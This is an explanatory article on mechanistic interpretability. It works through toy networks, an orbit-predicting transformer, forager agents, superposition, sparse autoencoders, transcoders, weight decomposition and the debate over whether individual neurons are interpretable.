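# Explaining how a trained neural network solves its task

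## What there is to explain once a network performs well

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network does its task, in terms of the calculations inside it. Researchers can train a network to continue a text, predict the path of a planet or find food in a simulated landscape, and can measure that it does so well, without anyone knowing what procedure it follows. The network must follow some procedure, because it is a fixed piece of arithmetic, but no person wrote that procedure down. A network that people have shown to do a stated task well is called a task-performing network, and the procedure it uses, encoded in its own numbers, is called its learned solution. The field starts with a task-performing network and tries to state its learned solution in a form a person can follow.

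### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a large formula made of small, similar pieces called units or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The multipliers are called weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The values that the units take are called activations, and these change from input to input.

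A network with two inner units is small enough to run by hand. Suppose its inputs, x and y, are each either 0 or 1. One unit computes a = max(0, x + y), the other computes b = max(0, x + y − 1), and the output is a − 2b. For the inputs 1 and 0, the activations are a = 1 and b = 0, so the output is 1. For 1 and 1, they are a = 2 and b = 1, so the output is 0. In general, the output is 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

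Networks of practical size come in several designs. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Anything it retains about earlier steps has to be in that list. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Its attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and brings in a mixture of what those positions hold, weighted by those shares. A head whose shares fall almost entirely on the previous token carries that token's information forward one place. Layers of heads alternate with layers of ordinary units. Heads and units are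 both components, the parts an explanation refers to.

Training begins with random weights, which give useless answers. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error on example data, in proportion to that weight's effect on the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The adjustments depend only on the error, so a readable method has no advantage over an unreadable one with the same error. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) explained in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* that researchers choose the architecture, the learning rule and the cost function (the measure of error), and the detailed computation emerges in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

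### Building first, understanding second

The idea that one should build a system that does a task before claiming to understand the task is older than these networks. In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and cognitive science, complained that cognitive psychologists were playing twenty questions with nature, testing either-or hypotheses one at a time and hoping that the answers would add up to the mind's algorithms. Newell doubted that they would. He asked for complete models that performed the task, because only a running model shows what the proposed mechanisms do together. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) renewed the argument for the study of the brain and quoted "What I cannot create, I do not understand," a sentence the physicist Richard Feynman left on a blackboard at his death.

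Newell's demand for a working program is a good test of theories, because a theory of vision that nobody can turn into a program that sees is missing something. But a working program doesn't guarantee understanding, since people routinely train networks they do not understand. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argued that small models with a few interpretable parameters will never account for complex feats of intelligence, which need a great deal of stored knowledge. They accepted that models with millions of weights are hard to understand, but noted that an experimenter can easily run millions of inputs through a network and look at whatever happens inside. Saxe and colleagues similarly point out that a researcher can read all of a network's weights and activations at every moment of training, which no one can do with an animal. They add that this still leaves open what it would mean to "understand"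 the network. A modeller who trains a network has therefore met Newell's demand at the start, but still has to do experiments to find out how the network works, although these are much easier to do on a network than on an animal.

### Reduction, levels and the full trace

Reduction is the attempt to explain what a whole network does in terms of its parts, what each part does, and how they are organised. For the two-unit network, the explanation is short. The first unit counts how many inputs are 1. The second counts how many 1s there are beyond the first 1. The output is the first count minus twice the second, so two 1s give an output of 0.

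That account sits at one of three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level states what problem the system solves, in this case whether two inputs differ, and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level states the representation and the steps, which here are to count the ones and then correct for the excess. The implementation level states what physically carries out the steps, here the particular weights (1, −1, −2 and so on) and the chip that multiplies them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies the scheme to trained networks and points out that researchers know essentially everything about the implementation level, to any precision they like, but lack the two levels above it.

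The imbalance matters because it makes one kind of explanation easy to produce. Anyone can write out every multiplication and addition that a network performs on a given input. This trace is correct and complete, and it gives the exact output because it is the calculation itself. For the two-unit network, it fits on one line and is mildly instructive. For a transformer with a hundred million weights, it contains roughly a hundred million multiplications per token, and a reader who worked through them all would have to start again to say anything about the next input. The trace doesn't show which numbers mattered or what any of them represented.

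Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that understanding requires compression. Someone who understands a pendulum can replace a long table of its positions with an equation and a starting point, and can fill in the rows that nobody measured. They admit that a short description is not enough, since a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. Giving the right outputs is not enough either. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same answers, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. A useful explanation therefore has to be much shorter than the trace and still match the network's intermediate steps. Such an explanation may not exist. Marr was thinking of computers, which engineers design to follow an algorithm. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that evolution did not have to produce brains that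 follow one, and gradient descent does not have to produce networks that do. Researchers also disagree about which level explains a network best.

### Fixing the phenomenon

"How does this network work?" has no definite answer until someone says which of its behaviours to explain. The phenomenon is the exact behaviour, on stated inputs and by a stated measure, that an explanation must account for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to specify the phenomenon precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation the explanation has to capture. In practice, that means choosing the inputs and the measure, as well as a contrast case and some rival hypotheses, which are easier to forget.

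A second small network shows why the rivals are needed. It computes c = max(0, x − y) and d = max(0, y − x), then outputs c + d.

| Inputs x, y | a | b | First network: a − 2b | c | d | Second network: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

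Both networks give the correct output on all four inputs for which the task is defined. The first counts and corrects, while the second subtracts each input from the other. No test on zeros and ones can tell them apart. The input in the last row can, but a researcher would think to try it only after forming both hypotheses. The right explanation also depends on the contrast case. To explain why the first network gives 0 for the inputs 1 and 1 but gives 1 for 1 and 0, we have to mention the second unit, which is active for 1 and 1 but not for 1 and 0. The explanation of why 1 and 1 gives the same output as 0 and 0 is a cancellation. A request just to explain the output 0 doesn't specify which of these explanations is wanted.

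Large networks raise the same problem, with more at stake. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one using features that remain reliable in other settings and the other using a shortcut that happens to work on the test. A high score shows that there is something to explain, but it doesn't identify the computation that produced it.

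### A transformer that predicts orbits

The clearest demonstration comes from planetary motion, where everyone agrees on the right theory. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which let him predict them very well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law can also be used to calculate things that the ellipses alone don't give, such as how hard the sun pulls. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trained transformer has only learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, or has also learned the law of force behind them.

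Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded each as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain and 1 is perfect. The transformer easily beat two baselines, repeating the last position and predicting the orbit's average position, and it could generate long orbits accurately.

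Vafa and colleagues then tested the transformer with what they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favor some rules over others when several fit the data. Under Newtonian mechanics, a solar system's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets in which the correct answer for each sequence was a simple function of that state, trained a copy of the transformer a little further on each one, and compared the copies' predictions on new sequences. If the network extrapolates from the Newtonian state, sequences in similar states should get similar predictions. But the copies often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different states.

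The team also tested the transformer more directly by having it predict the force itself. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our solar system and trained it to fill in the rest, which it did badly. They next trained it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits, to find the law its predictions followed. Five separate samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a control, they repeated the exercise with a simple predictor that had the true state as its input. It predicted the forces well and the search recovered the correct law in every sample, so the task was feasible for a predictor that extrapolated from the right quantities.

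Vafa and colleagues say the transformer behaves as if it had pieced together task-specific rules of thumb, and an experiment with the board game Othello gives this some support. They took networks that predict legal moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones, which suggests the networks had recovered enough of the board for the next move. These results don't establish that the transformer has only rules of thumb. The probe measures what a network turns into under further training, which is indirect evidence about what it computes while predicting orbits, and ruling out Newtonian mechanics does not identify the method it uses.

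Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *From Kepler to Newton* and found that the bins caused part of the failure. Each bin starts training with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins start out with nothing in common. Even after training, the best straight-line readout of a coordinate from those lists reached an R² of only 0.86, and a network needs a decent map of space to work out distances. The researchers therefore trained transformers on simplified orbits with continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs to keep errors from accumulating, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With two positions, the force could be read from the activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With a hundred, R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force, and the network's predictions were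 more accurate.

The network that scored better was therefore further from Newton's laws, but it may still have used a compact method, Kepler's. Vafa's experiment is much stronger evidence that the network does not apply Newton's laws than that its method has no short description. The evidence for Kepler's method is also incomplete, because Liu's team relied on readouts, which show that a quantity is present in the activations but not whether the network uses it.

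### Behaviour before the network is opened

The orbit transformer had an obvious measure of success and two famous hypotheses to test. Many tasks have neither, and for those it helps to study behaviour closely before looking at activations. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated foragers. Its environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees a 9 by 11 window of it. The agent must drink, sleep, avoid predators and find food in patches that run out and slowly refill. Its reward is highest while health, food, water and energy all stay above half. The agent is a recurrent network with a hidden state of 512 numbers, trained by trial and error. Each new life takes place in an arena it has never encountered.

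The reward curves showed that the agents learned to survive, but very little about how. In a later account for general readers, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), under the same title, contrast this with the video game Pong, which has essentially one way to do well, so a good score means the player can return the ball. Foraging allows many passable strategies. To find out which one the agents used, the team split the recorded paths into stretches and borrowed methods from research on animals. In a new arena, the agents first made loops out from the starting point and back, each in a new direction, until they had covered most of the ground. After that, they mostly went straight to patches they had already found. A statistical model of those choices showed that agents favoured patches they had visited more recently and where they had encountered more food animals, and avoided those where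 they had met more predators. The reward specified none of these behaviours and included no bonus for exploring.

One can try to explain behaviour described as "loops first, then returns to patches chosen on several grounds", but hardly behaviour described only as "high reward". Behaviour also constrained the possible mechanisms, since agents without recurrent memory did much worse. But behaviour could not settle whether the agents plan. An animal or agent heading for food may have worked out a route or may be deciding from moment to moment, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the two are very hard to tell apart from outside. So they examined the hidden state and found that a simple readout could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, which they take as a sign of implicit planning.

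That reading is open to doubt. The team had trained these agents with an extra objective, to report their own current position, and when they removed it they could no longer read out position. If an agent moves in regular patterns, a hidden state that holds its present position would be enough to guess fairly well where it will be in fifty steps, even if the agent does no planning. To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to change the hidden state and observe where the agent goes.

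### The order of the questions

Hu and colleagues propose an order for such experiments, based on the longer history of the same mistakes in neuroscience. Their most basic caution is that what researchers find depends partly on how they measure it, so the choice of measurement is part of the evidence.

An explanation can use neurons, groups of attention heads or patterns across thousands of units as its basic units, and the choice among them is itself a hypothesis. Clear results about individual neurons do not show that the behaviour is organised by neuron. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, experimenters can still read task variables from the population after excluding the cells that respond selectively to those variables.

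The next question is whether the network uses the information found there. The results on the ellipse readouts and the forager's future positions both leave this unanswered. Answering it usually means removing or altering the information and checking whether later stages change as expected.

Even a successful intervention doesn't establish what a component does. In the first small network, setting unit b to zero changes the answer for 1 and 1 from 0 to 2, which proves that b matters but does not yet show that it counts surplus ones. Hu gives the example of the zebra finch, which stops singing at once when one song region of its brain is briefly silenced, but has only a temporary deficit when that region is permanently destroyed. The effects differ because sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream. To establish a component's role, a researcher has to say what operation it performs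 and predict which quantities should change and which should not.

An explanation also has to show how the parts' roles fit together. When mice prepare a movement, activity in both halves of a motor area predicts it. After experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Each half therefore seems able to hold the plan alone and restore it in the other, which studying either half by itself would not have revealed.

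The last question is what stays constant when the training run, the size of the network or the task changes. Depending on the answer, the researcher may have to return to the start, and Hu and colleagues insist that the sequence is a loop that a single study may enter anywhere. They note that in language models, the algorithm that a group of components carries out has sometimes stayed much the same across training and scale while the components themselves changed. A researcher who had explained the behaviour by naming those components would have to start again with a different object.

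## Choosing the parts in which to describe the network

To explain a trained network by its parts, we first have to choose the parts. For the two-unit network, the units were good enough, since one sentence covers what each does. A large language model can have more than a million neurons, and many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have also tried describing networks by directions, learned features, pieces of the weights and the shapes that activity traces out across many neurons. All of these give results that look sensible, but some do so even on networks with random weights, so it helps to know what a wrong choice would look like.

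### Single neurons

Researchers started with neurons because they didn't have to construct them. Each neuron's sum goes through the nonlinear function separately, which makes the neuron a unit of the network's own arithmetic. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in the mid-2010s examined recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets.

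Many other neurons were hard to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of neurons in a small one-layer transformer on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

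If neurons are the wrong parts, an accurate description of a neuron will be a list of unrelated items, and ablating it (removing its contribution) will disturb several unrelated behaviours.

### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the activations represent. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. A network could also mix three features across three neurons, which would make every neuron polysemantic even though there are no more features than neurons.

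Suppose a network has to pass three features through two neurons, whose activations can be negative. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts for features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
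| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

To read out feature 2, the next layer multiplies the two activations by feature 2's pair of numbers, −0.5 and 0.87, adds the products and sets a negative result to zero. If only feature 2 is present, this gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. If only feature 1 is present, it gives −0.5, which becomes 0.

Neuron 1 alone can't distinguish feature 2 from feature 3, but the two neurons together can, as long as only one feature is present. When two features are present, both come out at half strength, and all three together cancel completely. The scheme therefore suits rare features. If each feature occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, about 1 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. That share rises to 57 per cent if each feature occurs in half of all inputs.

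Storing features in superposition is easier than calculating with them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) concludes that one toy network probably does not compute in superposition, although it appeared to compute 100 simple threshold functions with only 50 neurons. The paper found that the network mixes its inputs by another route.

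### Directions in activation space

In the table, the sensible parts are the three directions. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to large networks. It holds that each concept has a direction in activation space, that the network combines concepts by adding their directions, and that a larger amount of a direction means the concept is more strongly present. Two common techniques support the hypothesis because they often work well. A linear probe detects a concept using a fitted weighted sum of activations, and steering changes what the network does by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations.

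The hypothesis also predicts that doubling the amount of a direction will give more of the same concept, and that adding two directions will give both concepts. Both predictions can fail. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, the results prove that a direction can fail as a unit of description, but they don't show how often the directions in ordinary use fail. Still, testing a direction at one strength doesn't show what it does at another.

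### Sparse autoencoders

Even if directions are the right parts, there are infinitely many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to pick out a useful set. Let h be the list of activations at some point in the original network. The autoencoder turns h into a longer list f, whose entries are its learned features, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

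ĥ = Df + c

Here ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants to add. Each column of D is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction ĥ, and the whole set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total size of the features, with λ setting its weight. The penalty favours explanations in which only a few entries are active. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink f and lengthen the columns to avoid the penalty.

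The two-neuron example shows why this can work. If the autoencoder's dictionary consists of the table's three directions, then when feature 2 is present alone, f is (0, 1, 0), the error is zero and the penalty is λ. A dictionary made of the neurons' own axes would need two entries, of sizes 0.5 and 0.87, to rebuild the same activations, and the penalty would be 1.37λ. Training therefore pushes the dictionary towards the directions the network used. The penalty also introduces a small distortion, because the loss is lowest when an entry of f that should be 1 is 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 if λ is 0.2. Some later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries of f.

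The dictionary in this example can also be misleading if features 1 and 2 occasionally occur together. The three-entry dictionary reconstructs those inputs at half strength, with a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of λ. A fourth entry in the direction (0.5, 0.87), set to activate only when both features are present, removes the error and keeps the penalty at λ. In the solution with the lowest loss, the entries for features 1 and 2 are then zero on those inputs, although both features are present. A researcher reading the dictionary would find a fourth feature that the network never had, and unexplained gaps in when feature 1 activates.

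### Are the learned features the network's own?

Similar things happen at scale. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 entries. In a dictionary of 4,096 entries for the same network, that feature had split into three. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature for words beginning with S that failed to activate on "short" because a feature specific to that word activated instead. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a further autoencoder on a dictionary's own directions, and it split a feature for Einstein into scientist, Germany and famous person. Each of these dictionaries may describe the network reasonably, but they can't all be the list of its parts.

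The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random numbers at the start of its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders shared about 30 per cent of their features. The language model was the same each time, so the other features depend partly on the autoencoder.

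The reconstruction also leaves things out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time typically made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers had made this damage look small by reporting the model's loss on a linear scale, on which a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0. The first is much worse, because models improve more slowly as their loss falls. Bushnaq's estimate is also for a single layer, whereas studying a circuit requires inserting autoencoders at several layers at once.

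*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and, using the standard statistics of the day, found regions that predicted social emotions. The paper reviews reports that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One possible reason is that text already has sparse structure, which even a random network passes on. Features that people can label are therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned unless researchers compare them with features from an untrained copy.

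An autoencoder trained only on activations can find features that don't affect the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, instead train the autoencoder on contributions, which combine how active each neuron is with how it affects the output. In an image classifier, ablating 2 per cent of the channels picked out for the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. (A channel is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image.) The method needed fewer channels than the same procedure applied to activations. Training on contributions helps address whether the network uses a feature, but the results still depend on dictionary size.

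Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in an interview with Wiblin that sparse autoencoders had been the field's biggest bet and had not lived up to initial expectations. Sparse autoencoders can still suggest hypotheses, but the evidence is against treating their features as the network's actual parts.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how a layer turns one set of activations into the next. A transcoder replaces a layer of neurons. It takes the layer's input x and is trained to match the layer's output y with its own output ŷ, using the loss ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the same sparsity penalty. Because the transcoder is simpler than the layer it replaces, researchers can follow its features from one layer to another through fixed weights. They use it to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which features lead to which.

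A transcoder can match a layer's output by a method the layer doesn't use. Suppose a researcher trains one on the first of the two small networks that output 1 when their inputs differ, a − 2b and c + d. If the sparsity penalty counts each entry in proportion to its effect on the output, copying the network's actual method gives a total penalty of 6λ over the four input pairs: zero for two zeros, λ for each mixed pair and 4λ for two ones. The second network's method is just as accurate on these pairs and has a penalty of only 2λ, so training will favour it as the explanation of the first network. Testing the inputs 2 and 2 would again reveal the mistake.

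### Pieces of the weights

Since the learned solution is in the weights, one can also try to divide those directly. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes the network's entire list of weights as a sum of components. The network should need only a few components on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

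In the two-neuron example, the weights that carry the three features into the two neurons form a table with two rows and three columns, one column per feature. When only feature 1 is present, the other two columns multiply zeros, so deleting them changes nothing. The columns meet all three conditions, and the method recovers three parts from two neurons.

For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains them to reproduce the output. These estimates can be inaccurate, and the results depend heavily on the settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) therefore developed *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A small extra network predicts an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each piece on each input. Training multiplies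 each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. If g is 0, removing any fraction of that piece, along with any mixture of other unimportant pieces, must leave the output unchanged.

This approach has an advantage over dictionaries of activations because its pieces add up to the real weights, with little left over. But random removals can miss a rare combination that matters, and someone still has to work out what each piece does before it explains anything.

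Decomposition has also produced evidence about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that a recent method from the interpretability company Goodfire, VPD, finds fewer active components in a language model's neuron layers than those layers have neurons. If the neurons shared a much larger number of mechanisms, we would expect more components than neurons. Linsefors still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each position that every layer reads from and adds to, because the need for compression is much greater there. Superposition everywhere would be too noisy because of interference.

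### Shapes in a population

Some concepts need more than one dimension. Hewitt mentions that language models can represent the days of the week as points on a ring. If the points are evenly spaced, "three days later" is the same rotation from every starting day. A description with a separate feature for each day would need seven rules for this and wouldn't show that they are all the same rotation. Population geometry uses such shapes, spread across many neurons, as the parts of its description. It suits recurrent networks, whose hidden state moves along a path, and networks that do arithmetic on a circle.

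In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes multidimensional features in vision models, such as a rabbit feature with the ears and face in different places. For a film of a walking wolf, the recovered activations moved in step with the animal. Balsam thinks the model is tracking the object and its parts in three dimensions. The activations could also match the movement because similar frames produce similar activations, whether or not later layers use the shape they trace. To check whether later layers use it, a researcher would have to move the activations along the shape and see whether the output changes as the geometry predicts.

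Balsam expects no single kind of part to be best for the whole network, and suggests multi-dimensional features for the residual stream, neurons for the neuron layers, and parameter decomposition for attention.

### Networks trained to be easier to read

One can train a network to have readable parts instead of looking for them in an ordinary network. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a feature with many others.

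For each of several simple tasks, the team removed as many components as possible while the rest still did the task well. They removed a component by fixing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks with the same overall loss. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 components and 9 connections. One early neuron activates on any quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

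For another task, counting how deeply lists are nested, the circuit averaged over the preceding text. The team predicted that a long text would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did. This result is better evidence than a readable diagram, because the prediction could have failed.

These sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary networks of similar ability. The tasks studied are also very simple. And a circuit in a sparse network doesn't show how an ordinary network does the same task, although the team began training connections between the two kinds of network.

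### The argument that neurons are already legible

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this effort rests on a misreading. The essay revisits examples from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped write. The best known is the neuron for cats and cars. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, which would give it a single function. This explanation needs to be tested on V shapes without cats or cars, which should also activate the neuron if the explanation is correct.

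A car feature in InceptionV1 had also seemed to show superposition, because it appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

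The essay's main experiment was to retrain InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. This raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger networks had neurons for particular kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, the shortage of neurons in smaller networks should have forced unrelated concepts to share neurons.

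According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to detect an arbitrary mixture of things often began by detecting one thing and then expanded to related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The connection would be hard to guess from the end result alone.

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have strongly negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures depend on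 how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A lenient judge could find a connecting theme in almost any list, so the reliability of the percentages depends on the quality of the judging.

*Media Monitor* reports several objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the big picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the good news is limited and not a full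 solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### What would decide between the two views

Several groups have produced firmer evidence about neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, which removes one argument for using those features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those blocks raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.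 The team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, add that a neuron's output can be simpler than the list of things that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that chosen neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

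Even if individual neurons are legible, there may be too many of them to explain much. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A list of 286,000 labelled activations for one token is hard to understand for much the same reason as a full trace of the network's arithmetic.

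This helps to explain how Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent could both be roughly right. In the first small network, "counts the ones" and "counts the ones beyond the first" are correct labels for the two units, but a reader can't work out the output from them without also knowing that the second unit has a weight of −2. Someone who had labelled every neuron in a language model would still have to work out most of how the neurons combine to produce the output.

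A stronger test would replace the activations of all the neurons together with values predicted from their written descriptions. Tigges and colleagues ran a similar test on individual neurons. They ablated a neuron, put back activations simulated from its description, and recovered 73 per cent of the repairable damage on inputs where the neuron was strongly active. Small errors that are harmless in one neuron may still add up across hundreds of thousands. The test should use texts that are new to whoever wrote the descriptions, including some unusual ones, since testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of data determines how hard a network is to interpret. Researchers should express the remaining loss as lost training compute, as Bushnaq did, and run the same test with autoencoder features, random directions and an untrained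 network.

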